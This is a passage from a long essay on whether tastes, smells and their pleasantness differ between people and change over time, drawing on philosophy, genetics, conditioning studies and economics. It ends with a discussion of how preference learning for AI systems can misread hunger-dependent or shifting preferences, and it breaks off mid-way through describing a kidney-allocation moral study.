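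Careful testing could probably achieve more than Dennett suggests. People with parosmia after COVID-19 are real cases like Sanborn's. Coffee comes to taste different to them over a short period, which leaves little time for their memory of the old taste to drift. Many other foods also taste different to them, and researchers can identify the molecules responsible.

The two explanations lead to different predictions even when the change is slow. If Sanborn is right, another blend, or an altered version of the old one, might give him the taste he remembers, and he should love it at once. If Chase is right, no such adjustment will help, because he would recognise the old taste and dislike it. The company could also have asked both men in their first week to adjust a tone until it sounded as loud as the coffee tasted bitter. If Sanborn repeated the test now and chose a much quieter tone, and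 his hearing had not changed, the coffee would probably taste less bitter to him than it once did.

Dennett designed a harder case to defeat any test. A surgeon crosses the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test exactly as he did before the operation. His old sensations may have returned, or sugar may still taste salty and his memories may have changed to match. Even a complete account of his brain would not settle which of these happened, because it would not show whether the comparison with memory comes before or after the sensation. Dennett concludes that the private, intrinsic qualities that philosophers call *qualia* do not exist. His opponents can reply that there may be a fact about how sugar tastes to Chase even if nobody can discover it.

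Without resolving that dispute, we can count two sensations as the same if people detect, match and describe them alike, and if the early stages of the sensory system respond alike. Dennett grants that physiologists have good reasons to study such properties, though he would not call them qualia. On this definition, evidence could support or undermine Chase's story.

### Is pleasantness part of the taste?

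Chase tells his wife that the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes it. She says that he is being silly, because adding the dislike changes the experience. Dennett has an experienced beer drinker argue similarly that nobody could like the taste of the first sip, and that he would have given up beer if it had kept tasting that way. If he is right, beer is not really an acquired taste, because the taste people end up enjoying is not the one they started with.

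Chase and his wife disagree about what pleasantness is. Some philosophers hold that it is part of the sensation, like sweetness or warmth, while others hold that it is an attitude towards the sensation, so a taste is pleasant if the person tasting it likes it.

The best case for treating pleasantness as part of the sensation comes from pain. A toothache feels bad, and that seems to be why people dislike it. They don't seem to notice a neutral throbbing first and then come to dislike it. If the unpleasantness consisted in their dislike, it could not also explain that dislike. Treating pleasantness as part of the sensation also makes it easy to see how a newborn could enjoy sugar before forming anything as sophisticated as an attitude.

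The main argument for the attitude view is the variety of pleasures. A warm bath, a ripe peach and a burning curry seem to share no common feeling, only the fact that people like them. People also differ over whether they like sensations that seem too simple to misperceive. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who defended a version of this view, hated the feel of velvet, and it would be odd to blame that on a faulty sense of touch.

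Both arguments have replies. Shelly Kagan has suggested that pleasantness may be more like loudness than like a particular sound. Every sound has some loudness, even sounds as different as a trumpet's and a waterfall's, and pleasures could share a quality in the same way. Defenders of the attitude view can reply that the dislike in toothache is a direct reaction to the throbbing, so quick that we never feel the throbbing without it.

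The attitude also cannot simply be wanting, because wanting can occur without liking. If it is liking, we need an account of liking that does more than describe it as finding something pleasant.

If pleasantness is part of the sensation, Malebranche's premise is true by definition, because two people with exactly the same sensation cannot differ in how pleasant it is. But this doesn't settle whether two people can taste the same sweetness in honey, equally strong, and differ only in how pleasant it is. Both theories allow for that. If pleasantness is part of the sensation, it can vary while the rest of the sensation stays the same, and if it depends on an attitude toward the sensation, the attitude can vary while the whole sensation stays the same.

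Fullness changed only the later stage of monkeys' brain responses to glucose, which is some evidence of such a separation within one individual. We could call that later response either part of the sensation or an attitude towards it.

### Pain that does not bother the patient

A rare condition called *pain asymbolia* seems to separate a sensation from its unpleasantness more dramatically. After certain kinds of brain damage, patients say they feel pain when a doctor pricks or pinches them, and they can tell a sharp pain from a dull one, but it doesn't bother them. They barely pull away, and some smile or laugh. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in the 1920s, and in 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six patients, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex.

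This looks like excellent evidence for the attitude view. The patients apparently feel the same sensation as everyone else but don't dislike it. If unpleasantness were part of pain, they should have no pain to report.

But someone who thinks that unpleasantness is part of the sensation can say that the patients have lost one part of pain and kept the rest. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued along these lines that ordinary pain seems simple but has components that can occur separately. On this view, the patients still call what they feel "pain" because they recognise the part that remains, as someone with a blocked nose still recognises coffee.

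The patients may instead have lost something much broader. Berthier and colleagues found that they also failed to react normally to threatening gestures and verbal threats. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued that they no longer care about their bodies in the ordinary way, so pain has lost its importance along with every other sign of danger. If he is right, asymbolia shows what happens when someone stops caring about bodily damage, and is weaker evidence about the unpleasantness of pain in particular.

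The patients are also in Chase's position. They say they feel pain, but we cannot be sure it feels as it did before the injury. Their ability to detect and distinguish painful stimuli is some evidence that it does, and Chase would need to provide the same kind of evidence.

On any of these interpretations, a sensation recognisable as pain need not be unpleasant. This is a serious problem for Malebranche, who was sure that nobody likes pain and that the same sensation affects everyone alike. However, the condition only makes pain neutral. A patient who laughs at a pinprick isn't necessarily enjoying it, and there is no sign that these patients seek pain out. The chili eaters who enjoyed a cracker more while their mouths burned are better evidence that an ordinarily unpleasant sensation can add to someone's pleasure.

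### Ten smells in nine cultures

Smell is a good sense for comparing people because researchers can give everyone the same molecule. *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues, 2022) tested 225 people from nine non-Western communities, including hunter-gatherers in the rainforests of Malaysia and Thailand, farmers in Ecuador and office workers in Mexico City. Each person sniffed ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and arranged them from most to least pleasant. This required no numbers or rating scales, which some of the communities do not use.

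The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these rankings came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which molecule it was | 41% |
| The person's culture | 6% |
| Differences between individuals, including noise | 54% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Culture mattered little, as two people from the same community agreed only slightly more than two from different communities. To check that their method could have detected a strong effect of culture, Arshamian and colleagues scrambled the data so that each community had its own order of preference. The share of variation explained by culture then rose to 41 percent. When they assigned people to cultures at random, culture still appeared to explain 2 percent, so some of the 6 percent it explained in the real data may be due to chance.

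They also trained a computer model to predict pleasantness from a molecule's structure, using ratings of 466 other odours by people in New York. For each community, the model's predictions matched the average ranking better than the ranking of a randomly chosen member did. The structure of a molecule evidently helps make it pleasant or unpleasant to most people. This supports Burke's belief in a common standard, although the researchers point out that the agreement could come from experiences all humans share as well as from inborn preferences.

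These percentages depend partly on how the study was done. The researchers chose ten odours that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant, including isovaleric acid, which causes much of the stench of body odour, and vanillin, which gives vanilla its smell. People will agree more readily about sweat and vanilla than about two pleasant flowers, so a set of similar odours would probably have produced a smaller share for the molecule. The individual share includes careless or inconsistent answers as well as personal taste. Humidity may also have affected some of the pens at one rainforest site.

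The small share that culture explains may not apply to food either. Arshamian and colleagues mention fermented herring, a Swedish delicacy whose smell has been called the most repulsive in the world. A Swede who loves it has smelled it at parties, knowing what it was and eating it as part of a meal, whereas a single molecule in a pen has no such associations. Labels alone can make a large difference. In an experiment published in 2001, Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef found that people rated the same mixture of acids as much more pleasant when it was called Parmesan cheese than when it was called vomit.

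Associations can also change within a culture. *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* found that men and women in New York differed in which odours they liked, but not in the ways earlier studies had reported. It suggests that the odours had different associations in the 1920s and 1980s. Perfume users in the study gave higher ratings to several odours that perfumers use. They may have learned to like those odours from perfume, or wear perfume because they already liked the odours.

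All this evidence shows that people respond differently to the same molecule, and that most of the differences are not between cultures. A hunter-gatherer who ranks a scented pen fourth and a neighbour who ranks it ninth may perceive different smells, or perceive the same smell and enjoy it to different degrees. Rankings are also relative, so the neighbour may like the smell just as much but like eight others more.

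Asking people about more than pleasantness helps a little in separating differences in sensation from differences in liking. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, had 909 people in 16 regions of the world rate odours on 12 qualities. Region explained about 10 percent of the variation in ratings overall, 17 percent for intensity and 8 percent for pleasantness. This could mean that sensations differed more between regions than likings did, though people in some regions may just be readier to call things strong.

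### The smell of androstenone

Androstenone, a steroid related to testosterone, is one of the few odours for which researchers have traced differences in liking to a difference in the nose. It occurs in human sweat and urine and in the meat of male pigs. According to *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone*, some people find it sweet and floral, like vanilla, while others say it smells of sweat and urine. Many people cannot smell it at all, and estimates of their share range from 1.8 to 75 percent depending on the test.

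Keller, Zhuang and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2007 study, *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception*. They put 337 human smell receptors into cells in a dish and exposed them to androstenone. Only one, OR7D4, responded strongly. Some people carry a version of the OR7D4 gene that produces a barely working receptor. The researchers then read this gene in about 400 New Yorkers who had rated 66 odours.

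People with one working copy and one impaired copy found androstenone weaker than people with two working copies did. Of all 66 odours, only androstenone and a close chemical relative differed in perceived strength between these groups. Those with an impaired copy also found the two steroids less unpleasant, and they were less likely to call androstenone "sickening" and more likely to say it smelled like vanilla. People with an unusually sensitive version of the receptor tended to find the steroids stronger and nastier, though there were only seven of them.

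*Nose thyself* (Zhang and Firestein, 2007) reports that this one gene explained 39 percent of the variation in how strong the steroids seemed and 19 percent of the variation in how pleasant they were. That is a lot for a single gene, but it leaves most of the variation in pleasantness unexplained. Some people with two working copies of the gene cannot smell androstenone, and some people with no working copies can, so other receptors must contribute.

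Studies of other groups have replicated this result. In a study involving pork, *Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception*, Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues (2012) again found that people with two working copies of the gene were more sensitive to androstenone. In *From musk to body odor*, Li, Kamarck and colleagues (2022) confirmed in 1,000 Han Chinese participants that the gene is linked to how strong androstenone smells.

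This is the kind of case Malebranche had in mind. Two people sniff the same molecule, their organs respond differently, and one smells vanilla where the other smells urine. They disagree about androstenone, but they may agree about how pleasant each smell is. The "vanilla" reports could partly reflect how people use words, because people with the impaired copy also used some descriptions more often for real vanillin. The difference in how strong the smell seems is better established, since it also appeared when the researchers measured the smallest amount people could detect.

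Androstenone therefore shows that the same stimulus can be much more unpleasant to one person than to another. It cannot show that this is true of the same sensation, because the sensation also differs between people. It also doesn't show that every disagreement about smells comes from differences in the nose, as Malebranche would have expected.

Li and colleagues provide some support for him on that point. They searched the whole genome for variants that affected how people perceived ten odours, and every variant that affected how pleasant an odour seemed also affected how strong it seemed. But such a search could miss genes that influence how the brain evaluates smells, because each may have only a small effect on the perception of many odours. Receptor genes are relatively easy to find because one can have a large effect on the perception of a single odour. The search also would not detect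 the effects of experience, which can change liking without any difference in genes.

Their results for Galaxolide, a synthetic musk, also show that how strong a smell seems and how much people like it can vary separately. In the Chinese group, people with two copies of one receptor variant ranked its strength about a third of the scale lower. Yet when the researchers combined this group with one from New York, they found no variant that significantly affected how pleasant Galaxolide smelled to people.

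To test the question about sensations directly, researchers would have to see whether people whose noses respond alike to a smell still disagree about it. They could choose participants with the same versions of the relevant receptor genes, check that they detect the odour at the same concentration, and ask them to match its strength and quality to other odours. If some of these people still enjoyed the smell and others found it disgusting, Malebranche could keep his premise only by supposing a difference that the tests had missed. If the disagreement largely disappeared, he would have been right about that smell, though not necessarily about coffee, velvet or chili.

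## Do acquired likes and dislikes last?

A learned reaction can disappear and then return. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him may lose the fear after a year of meeting friendly ones, then feel it again when a dog runs up to him in an unfamiliar town. Either meeting friendly dogs erased what he learned from the bite and he has since relearned it, or he never unlearned it.

### Extinction is not erasure

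The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats extinction, in which a cue keeps appearing without its outcome, as unlearning. Suppose pairings have raised the strength of a prediction, V, to 0.97, with a learning rate of 0.3. When the outcome stops coming, L falls to 0, and V drops to 0.68, 0.48 and 0.33 over the next three presentations. After ten it is 0.03, and the animal should behave almost as if it had never learned the association. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this implication the rule's main weakness, and most researchers agree that it is wrong.

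Extinguished responses can return after time alone (*spontaneous recovery*), after a single reminder, such as a shock without the cue (*reinstatement*), or after a change of place (*renewal*).

*Experimental renewal in human participants* introduces renewal with its classic demonstration, a 1983 experiment by Bouton and King. Rats in one box heard a tone followed by a shock, until the tone alone frightened them enough to interrupt their lever-pressing for food. Some rats then heard the tone without shocks in the same box, while others heard it in a noticeably different one. The tone was at first no less frightening in the second box, and the fear faded there much as it did in the original box.

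Bouton and King then tested the rats in the first box. Those that had lost their fear in the second box were afraid of the tone again. They could evidently tell the boxes apart, so a failure to notice the change does not explain why the first move had no effect on their fear. The rats' fear of the tone carried over to a new place, but most of what they later learned about its safety did not.

The rats might have feared the first box itself, since they had been shocked there. *Experimental renewal in human participants* reports two experiments that produced renewal in people while separating it from simple associative explanations like this one.

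Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, conclude that extinction is, at least in part, a new lesson tied to its context, meaning the surroundings where the animal learned it. After extinction, the tone has two meanings, and the surroundings help determine which one the rat retrieves. Bouton explains spontaneous recovery the same way, treating the passage of time as another change of context.

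Gregory Quirk tested rats at delays of up to 14 days after extinction and found that their fear was greater at longer delays. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* offers a rival explanation of such spontaneous recovery, proposing that extinction creates an inhibition that holds the fear back and then decays. If the inhibition is tied to the place where extinction happened, fear should recover less over time in animals tested elsewhere. According to the paper, no known experiment had tested this prediction.

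If learned safety is specific to places, teaching it in several places should help. *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression* tested this in mice. Two days after extinction, mice that had it in several contexts froze less in new places than mice that had it in only one. This advantage was gone after 30 days, and there was no advantage at either time in the place where the mice had learned the fear.

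### Replacing the outcome

Counterconditioning pairs the cue with an opposite outcome, while extinction presents it alone. *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* compared the two methods by measuring how much more people's pupils widened at a threatening cue than at a harmless one. The researchers report that one day later, this difference had grown in the extinction group and shrunk in the counterconditioning group.

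This is encouraging but weak evidence. Missing data left only 15 people in each group, and each change was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for change only in the expected direction. The printed averages for the extinction group also fall from 0.11 to 0.04, although the text describes a rise. This is presumably a misprint.

Acquired liking may resist extinction more than fear does. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* combined seven experiments in which people came to like or dislike things through the results of their own actions. Presenting those things without the results did little to change the new preferences. Ratings did fall in the one experiment designed to reverse the results, a procedure called counterconditioning. But counterconditioning had little effect on preferences that participants had acquired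 more indirectly, when a neutral item shared an outcome with something they already liked or disliked.

Hofmann and colleagues' much larger meta-analysis, by contrast, found that evaluative conditioning was weaker after extinction. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a liking can weaken without disappearing and the seven experiments used different procedures from the usual pairing of pictures. Liking could also plausibly outlast expectation because someone can like a picture without expecting anything to follow it, so seeing it alone contradicts no expectation. Extinction probably weakens many acquired likings without removing them.

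### How long does a taste aversion last?

The psychologist Martin Seligman once ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and became ill that night. He later learned that he probably had flu, but he still could not stand the sauce. *Classical Conditioning*, which retells the story, suggests that the sauce itself had come to taste bad to him and did not merely signal nausea. This would help explain why learning about the flu made no difference.

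*Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* states that many adults still avoid foods that upset their stomachs in childhood, but it offers this as common experience, without survey figures. Surveys that ask adults which foods they have an aversion to and when it began would not easily settle the matter, because they miss the aversions that faded. People who happily eat a food that once made them ill have often forgotten the episode. A better test would follow people for years after an aversion forms, but Ilene Bernstein's ice cream tests ended after months.

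Some parts of an aversion fade faster than others. In *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion*, animals tasted saccharin and then received a large dose of lithium chloride. Three days later they avoided salt as well, although salt had never made them ill. A single harmless taste of salt weakened that wider aversion, but the animals still avoided saccharin.

Repeated tasting may not be the only way to overcome a human food aversion. *Reversal of Conditioned Food Aversion Using a Cognitive Intervention* describes a randomised trial in which healthy women ate a hummus they liked, and then the same hummus with a large amount of fat hidden in it. The fatty hummus tasted the same but made them feel bad afterwards, and they came to react to the ordinary hummus in the same way. A cognitive intervention reversed this reaction, but a sham intervention did not. However,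 the women reported no significant nausea, which seems to be what makes a food come to taste bad, so the trial does not show that a cognitive intervention would reverse an aversion like Seligman's to béarnaise.

### Food preferences from childhood to adulthood

Almost all the long-term evidence concerns what people eat, not what they like. The longest study, reported in *Tracking Dietary Patterns over 20 Years from Childhood through Adolescence*, followed 1,768 Finns, aged 3 to 18 at the start, for 21 years. Researchers scored each person on two patterns, a traditional Finnish diet and a health-conscious one. Scores at the beginning and end correlated at 0.32 for the traditional diet and 0.38 for the health-conscious one, so the early scores accounted for only about 10 and 14 percent of the later variation.

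Forty-one percent of those who began in the top fifth for traditional eating were still there 21 years later, about twice the 20 percent expected by chance. For health-conscious eating the figure was 38 percent. Diets were more stable in people who had been 15 to 18 at the start than in younger children. The study asked people to recall what they had eaten over 48 hours. Two unusual days could put someone in the wrong fifth, so people's real habits were probably more stable than these figures show.

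Intake of individual foods can be even less stable. *The tracking of dietary intakes of children and adolescents in Sweden* measured stability over six years with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people stay in the same category no more often than by chance and 1 when everyone does. Between childhood and adolescence, kappa was 0.30 for milk and yoghurt, but only 0.11 for vegetables, 0.10 for fruit and 0.06 for bread.

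*Towards a More Sustainable Nutrition* claims that food preferences begin early and remain constant to adulthood, which looks too strong. The review describes a British study of 6,177 children that found virtually identical dietary patterns at ages four and seven, but this does not show whether the same children followed the same patterns at both ages. If half of a class likes broccoli and half hates it, and every child then switches sides, the class average stays the same.

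Comparing age groups can also overstate how much children change. *The Development of Appetite* found that older children scored lower than younger ones on several traits that lead children to avoid food, such as eating slowly. But when the researchers followed individual children, they saw little change with age, and children's traits tended to persist.

Eating habits can also persist without the desire behind them. In *Theory of Food*, 154 omnivores recalled how much grain they had eaten as children. Their answers correlated at 0.50 with how much grain they ate as adults, but at only 0.30 with how much they wanted to eat it. Among 74 vegetarians, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.13, and the second was not statistically significant. Participants relied on memory, and adults who eat a lot of bread may assume they always did. Still, we would expect such a gap if custom, price and whoever does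 the cooking keep people eating foods they no longer particularly want.

### Do people expect their tastes to change?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages know they have changed but expect to stay roughly as they are. In one of their studies, 7,130 adults who had volunteered through a French television programme's website named their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend. Half said whether each answer would have been different ten years earlier, and the others predicted whether it would be different in ten years.

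The researchers compared how many changes people predicted for the next ten years with how many changes people ten years older remembered from the same decade of life, such as from 30 to 40. At every stage from 18 to 68, people predicted fewer changes than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among the oldest participants.

However, the elders' memories might have been wrong. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves rather than data about actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues' paper partly addresses this for personality, using data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 would mean no change, the Americans' two tests agreed at 0.52, the French volunteers' current and remembered personalities at 0.51, and their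 current and predicted personalities at 0.65. The volunteers apparently remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. People who take a test twice answer somewhat differently even if they have not changed, which lowers the American figure, whereas the French volunteers described both their selves in one sitting. Real change may therefore have been smaller than 0.52 implies, in which case the predictions were closer to the truth and the memories exaggerated the change. The researchers had no such data for preferences. They argued instead that people are unlikely to misremember something as simple as who their best friend was. This is reasonable for friends but less so for favourite films, and the researchers dropped the film question because more than 200 people had left it blank.

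The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which Berreby explains in an article for Big Think. A woman might think that each of her five favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing within ten years. If she is asked about each one separately, she should answer "the same" every time, because that is the more likely outcome. Yet she expects two of the five to change, and if she is right, she will report two changes ten years later. Her predictions and her later memories will differ even though she made no mistake.

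A detail in the paper's supplement supports Ellenberg. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories for clarity. The standardised difference between predictions and memories was 0.19 with two categories, but only 0.06 on the original scale, which let people express some doubt. The smaller difference was still statistically significant.

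Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed as a person over the past ten years and how much they would change over the next ten. People again predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This result addresses Ellenberg's objection for change in general, but not for food or music, and it still relies on memory. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but the evidence is weaker for their tastes than the paper's title suggests.

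In a final study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. The other group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform that week. The researchers conclude that people overpay to indulge tastes they may not keep. However, the two groups were pricing different bands, and the lower price may partly reflect a decline in some of the older bands rather than in people's liking for them.

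### Preferences that people construct when asked

The food studies and the predictions both depend on people already having a preference to measure. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested a case in which people may have no preference until someone asks. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends to pay for a turn at painting a fence.

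In one experiment, 146 students at Berkeley were told that Ariely, their professor, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. Half were asked whether, hypothetically, they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. In the first group, 3 percent said they would pay, while 59 percent of the second group said they would attend for the money. Everyone then learned that the reading was free. Among those who had been asked about paying, 35 percent wanted to hear when and where it would take place, compared with 8 percent of those who had been asked about being paid.

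In a second experiment, students at MIT priced poetry readings of one, three and six minutes. Those who had first considered paying offered to pay, while those who had first considered being compensated demanded payment. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so an economist who saw only one group's prices would think the students knew what poetry was worth to them.

Students might have inferred something about the reading from the first question, since people don't usually pay an audience to attend a good one. To try to rule this out, Ariely read aloud for a minute in the third experiment, so that everyone knew what to expect. The last digit of each student's social security number then determined which of the two questions they answered, and both were visible on the page. The difference remained, with 49 percent of those who had considered paying willing to attend for free,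 compared with 9 percent of the others.

However, the average student in each group wanted to be paid to attend, $1.13 in one group and $4.46 in the other. The question therefore changed how bad the reading seemed to the average student and made some unwilling students willing, but it did not make the reading seem pleasant on average. The study also measured only whether students said they would attend, not whether they enjoyed any poetry.

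Ariely and colleagues chose the poetry reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. Food poisoning, for example, is unlikely to become attractive because people are asked whether they would pay for it. But the researchers say many important choices, such as whom to marry or where to live, involve mixtures of experiences that are harder to evaluate than a poem. If people decide such a question once and then try to be consistent, their preferences may last for years even though they began by accident, so a preference's stability does not prove that it reflects a settled taste.

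### Are tastes fixed after all?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They thought that when behaviour changes, economists should look for changes in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill. In their view, attributing the change to tastes meant abandoning the search for an explanation.

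One of their examples is a woman who listens to good music and wants more of it the more she hears. Most people would say that she has acquired a taste for music. Stigler and Becker say that she always wanted musical *appreciation*, and has become better at producing it:

satisfaction = U(M, Z)

M = f(t, S)

M is the appreciation she gets from music, and Z is everything else she values. She produces M from the time she spends listening, t, and her skill as a listener, S. Her skill grows with her education and her past appreciation of music. The function U, which represents her tastes, never changes.

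Suppose f is time multiplied by skill, and an hour of her time is worth $20. As a beginner with a skill of 1, she gets one unit of appreciation an hour, so each unit costs her $20. When her skill reaches 2, she gets two units an hour, and each costs $10. Because appreciation has become cheaper, she consumes more of it. If she goes from 5 units a week to 14, her listening rises from five hours to seven. If she goes only to 8, it falls to four hours, although she gets more out of music than before.

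Listening to music is also an investment, because an hour today makes later hours more rewarding. Young people have an extra reason to listen, since they have more years in which to benefit. The theory therefore implies that the growing attachment to music may be stronger in youth than in old age.

Heroin works in reverse. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to feel the same euphoria and gets less of it. If he is reluctant to give up euphoria, he takes more heroin to make up for the loss. Higher prices should therefore reduce heroin use only a little, but greatly reduce the time or money spent on habits like music.

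Economists could check that prediction. Stigler and Becker also concede that their approach might be wrong if behaviour stayed the same while prices and incomes changed, though they attribute some such stability to the cost of gathering information and learning new skills. They add that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by whether it explains more than its rivals.

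A critic in Mises Daily objects that they have ruled out changes of taste by definition, by relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital". The objection is fair if economists infer a listener's skill from how much she listens, because any change in her listening would then confirm the theory. It is less fair if they measure skill separately, for instance by testing whether she recognises a theme when it returns in another key. It would count against the theory if people's listening changed while their skill, income, knowledge and the cost of their time stayed the same.

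The poetry experiment comes close to such a case. A random digit changed what students would accept, without changing their income or the cost of their time or teaching them anything about the reading. Seligman's aversion to béarnaise sauce is also hard for the theory to explain. Learning that the sauce was probably harmless should have raised its value to him, but it still tasted bad. Stigler and Becker could say that the illness had destroyed some of his capacity to enjoy béarnaise, but that would describe the aversion without explaining it. A rat's sudden appetite for brine is easier for them to explain, because a shortage of salt is a change of circumstances and the rat's underlying rule may be constant.

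Evidence about music is consistent with their account but doesn't support it over others. *Demand*, a chapter in a handbook of cultural economics, cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Training may have made difficult music more rewarding, but people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

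The chapter also mentions a rival theory, *learning by consuming*, in which people discover what they like through experience. A beginner who attends ten concerts might learn that she doesn't care for them, whereas on Stigler and Becker's account she should find music more rewarding as her skill grows. Researchers could compare the two theories by giving randomly chosen beginners a year of free concerts and testing their skill before and after. If many became better listeners but wanted to hear less music, growing skill would not be enough to explain what they like. Stigler and Becker wrote that exposure increases the demand for good music only "for some persons", and said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

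## What can an AI system learn from preferences that move?

Stigler and Becker assumed that tastes stay fixed, and told economists to explain changes in behaviour by looking for what else had changed. Developers who train AI systems on human choices often make the same assumption but don't look for other changes. They ask people once which of two options is better and train a system to predict the answer. This is a form of *value learning*, which means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. If people were hungry or tired when they chose, the system may learn a preference they held only that day.

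### From choices to scores

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which developers use to train chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its three parts. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, while limiting how far it can drift from its earlier behaviour.

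A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the gap between the two scores. The chance of choosing A is 50 percent when the gap is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and 27 percent when it is −1. Developers adjust the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains. If people pick A 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

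The formula allows for inconsistency by treating the other 27 choices as chance. That is reasonable if people's attention slipped. But the model also treats as chance the effect of anything missing from its data, such as how long ago the person ate.

### A woman who is sometimes hungry

Suppose a woman often chooses between stew and fruit. She picks the stew 90 percent of the time when she is hungry and 20 percent of the time when she is full. Developers record equal numbers of her choices in each state, but not whether she was hungry or full.

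| | Chooses stew | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 90% | 2.2 |
| Full | 20% | −1.4 |
| Pooled | 55% | 0.2 |

The woman has clear preferences that reverse depending on whether she is hungry, but the small gap between the pooled scores makes her look nearly indifferent. A system that always served the dish with the higher score would bring her stew every day and match her choice 55 percent of the time. A system that chose stew or fruit based on whether she was hungry could match it 85 percent of the time.

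More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty in the system's estimate of 0.2 for the gap, but data collected at other times could reverse the result. If three-quarters of the choices came just after meals, she would have picked stew only 37.5 percent of the time, and the gap would be −0.5. The system would then always serve fruit, even though her tastes had not changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call an unrecorded influence of this kind *hidden context*. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), they prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks options by how often each one beats the others. With more than two options, this can produce odd results. Suppose that on three days in five the woman prefers stew to fruit and fruit to toast, and on the other two days fruit to toast and toast to stew.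 Stew beats each of the others on 60 percent of days. Fruit beats stew on 40 percent of days and toast every day, an average of 70 percent. If researchers ask about each pair equally often, fruit gets the highest score, even though she usually prefers stew.

Fruit is a sensible compromise if she must eat the same thing every day, because she never ranks it last, but it is a poor choice if the system can find out what kind of day it is. Averaging the two rankings would give the same result if they belonged to different people, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that such averaging can erase a minority's strong preferences.

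### Why did she change her answer?

If the woman chooses stew on Monday and fruit on Thursday, at least four things could explain the difference. Her answer may be noise, because she was almost indifferent or misread the question. She may have a *state-dependent preference*, a stable rule under which she wants stew only when hungry. Her taste may have changed for good, perhaps because stew made her ill on Tuesday. Or she may have learned that the stew contains far more salt than her doctor allows and made a better-informed judgement.

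Different data would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Noise | Her answers vary even when they ask again within minutes, in both directions |
| State-dependent preference | Her answers follow her hunger, and the old one returns when the hunger does |
| Lasting change | The new answer persists for months, whether or not she is hungry and wherever they ask |
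| Better-informed judgement | People who receive the information at random change their answers more than people who don't |

Asking twice in one sitting is especially useful for telling whether a preference changes with hunger. If the woman doesn't remember her first answer, her two answers will agree 82 percent of the time when she is hungry and 68 percent when she is full, an average of 75 percent. If researchers ask once in each state, her answers will agree only 26 percent of the time. Someone who picked stew 55 percent of the time in every state would have the same pooled choices, but her answers would agree about half the time on both tests.

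It is harder to show that a change is lasting, because an extinguished fear can return weeks later or in a new place. The explanations can also combine. For example, a single day of drinking brine left Greenwood's rats with a lasting preference for plain water.

Better information is the hardest cause of change to identify from behaviour alone, because false information can change choices too, as it did for the students who wrongly believed that strawberry ice cream had once made them ill. Someone has to check that the information is true before calling a new judgement better informed. Researchers should also ask the woman to taste the stew. If she still enjoys it but orders fruit, only her judgement has changed.

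When a preference appears to change, the person may not have changed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines cases in which rewording two answers reverses a reward model's ranking of them, even though the answers' meaning and people's own ranking stay the same. Developers should rule out such a reversal before they conclude that someone's tastes have changed.

### Who should get the kidney?

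Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over periods of up to two weeks. Each question described two hypothetical patients who needed a kidney when only one was available. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, dependent children, past violent crimes and how much the patient used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice, with the features and patients reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

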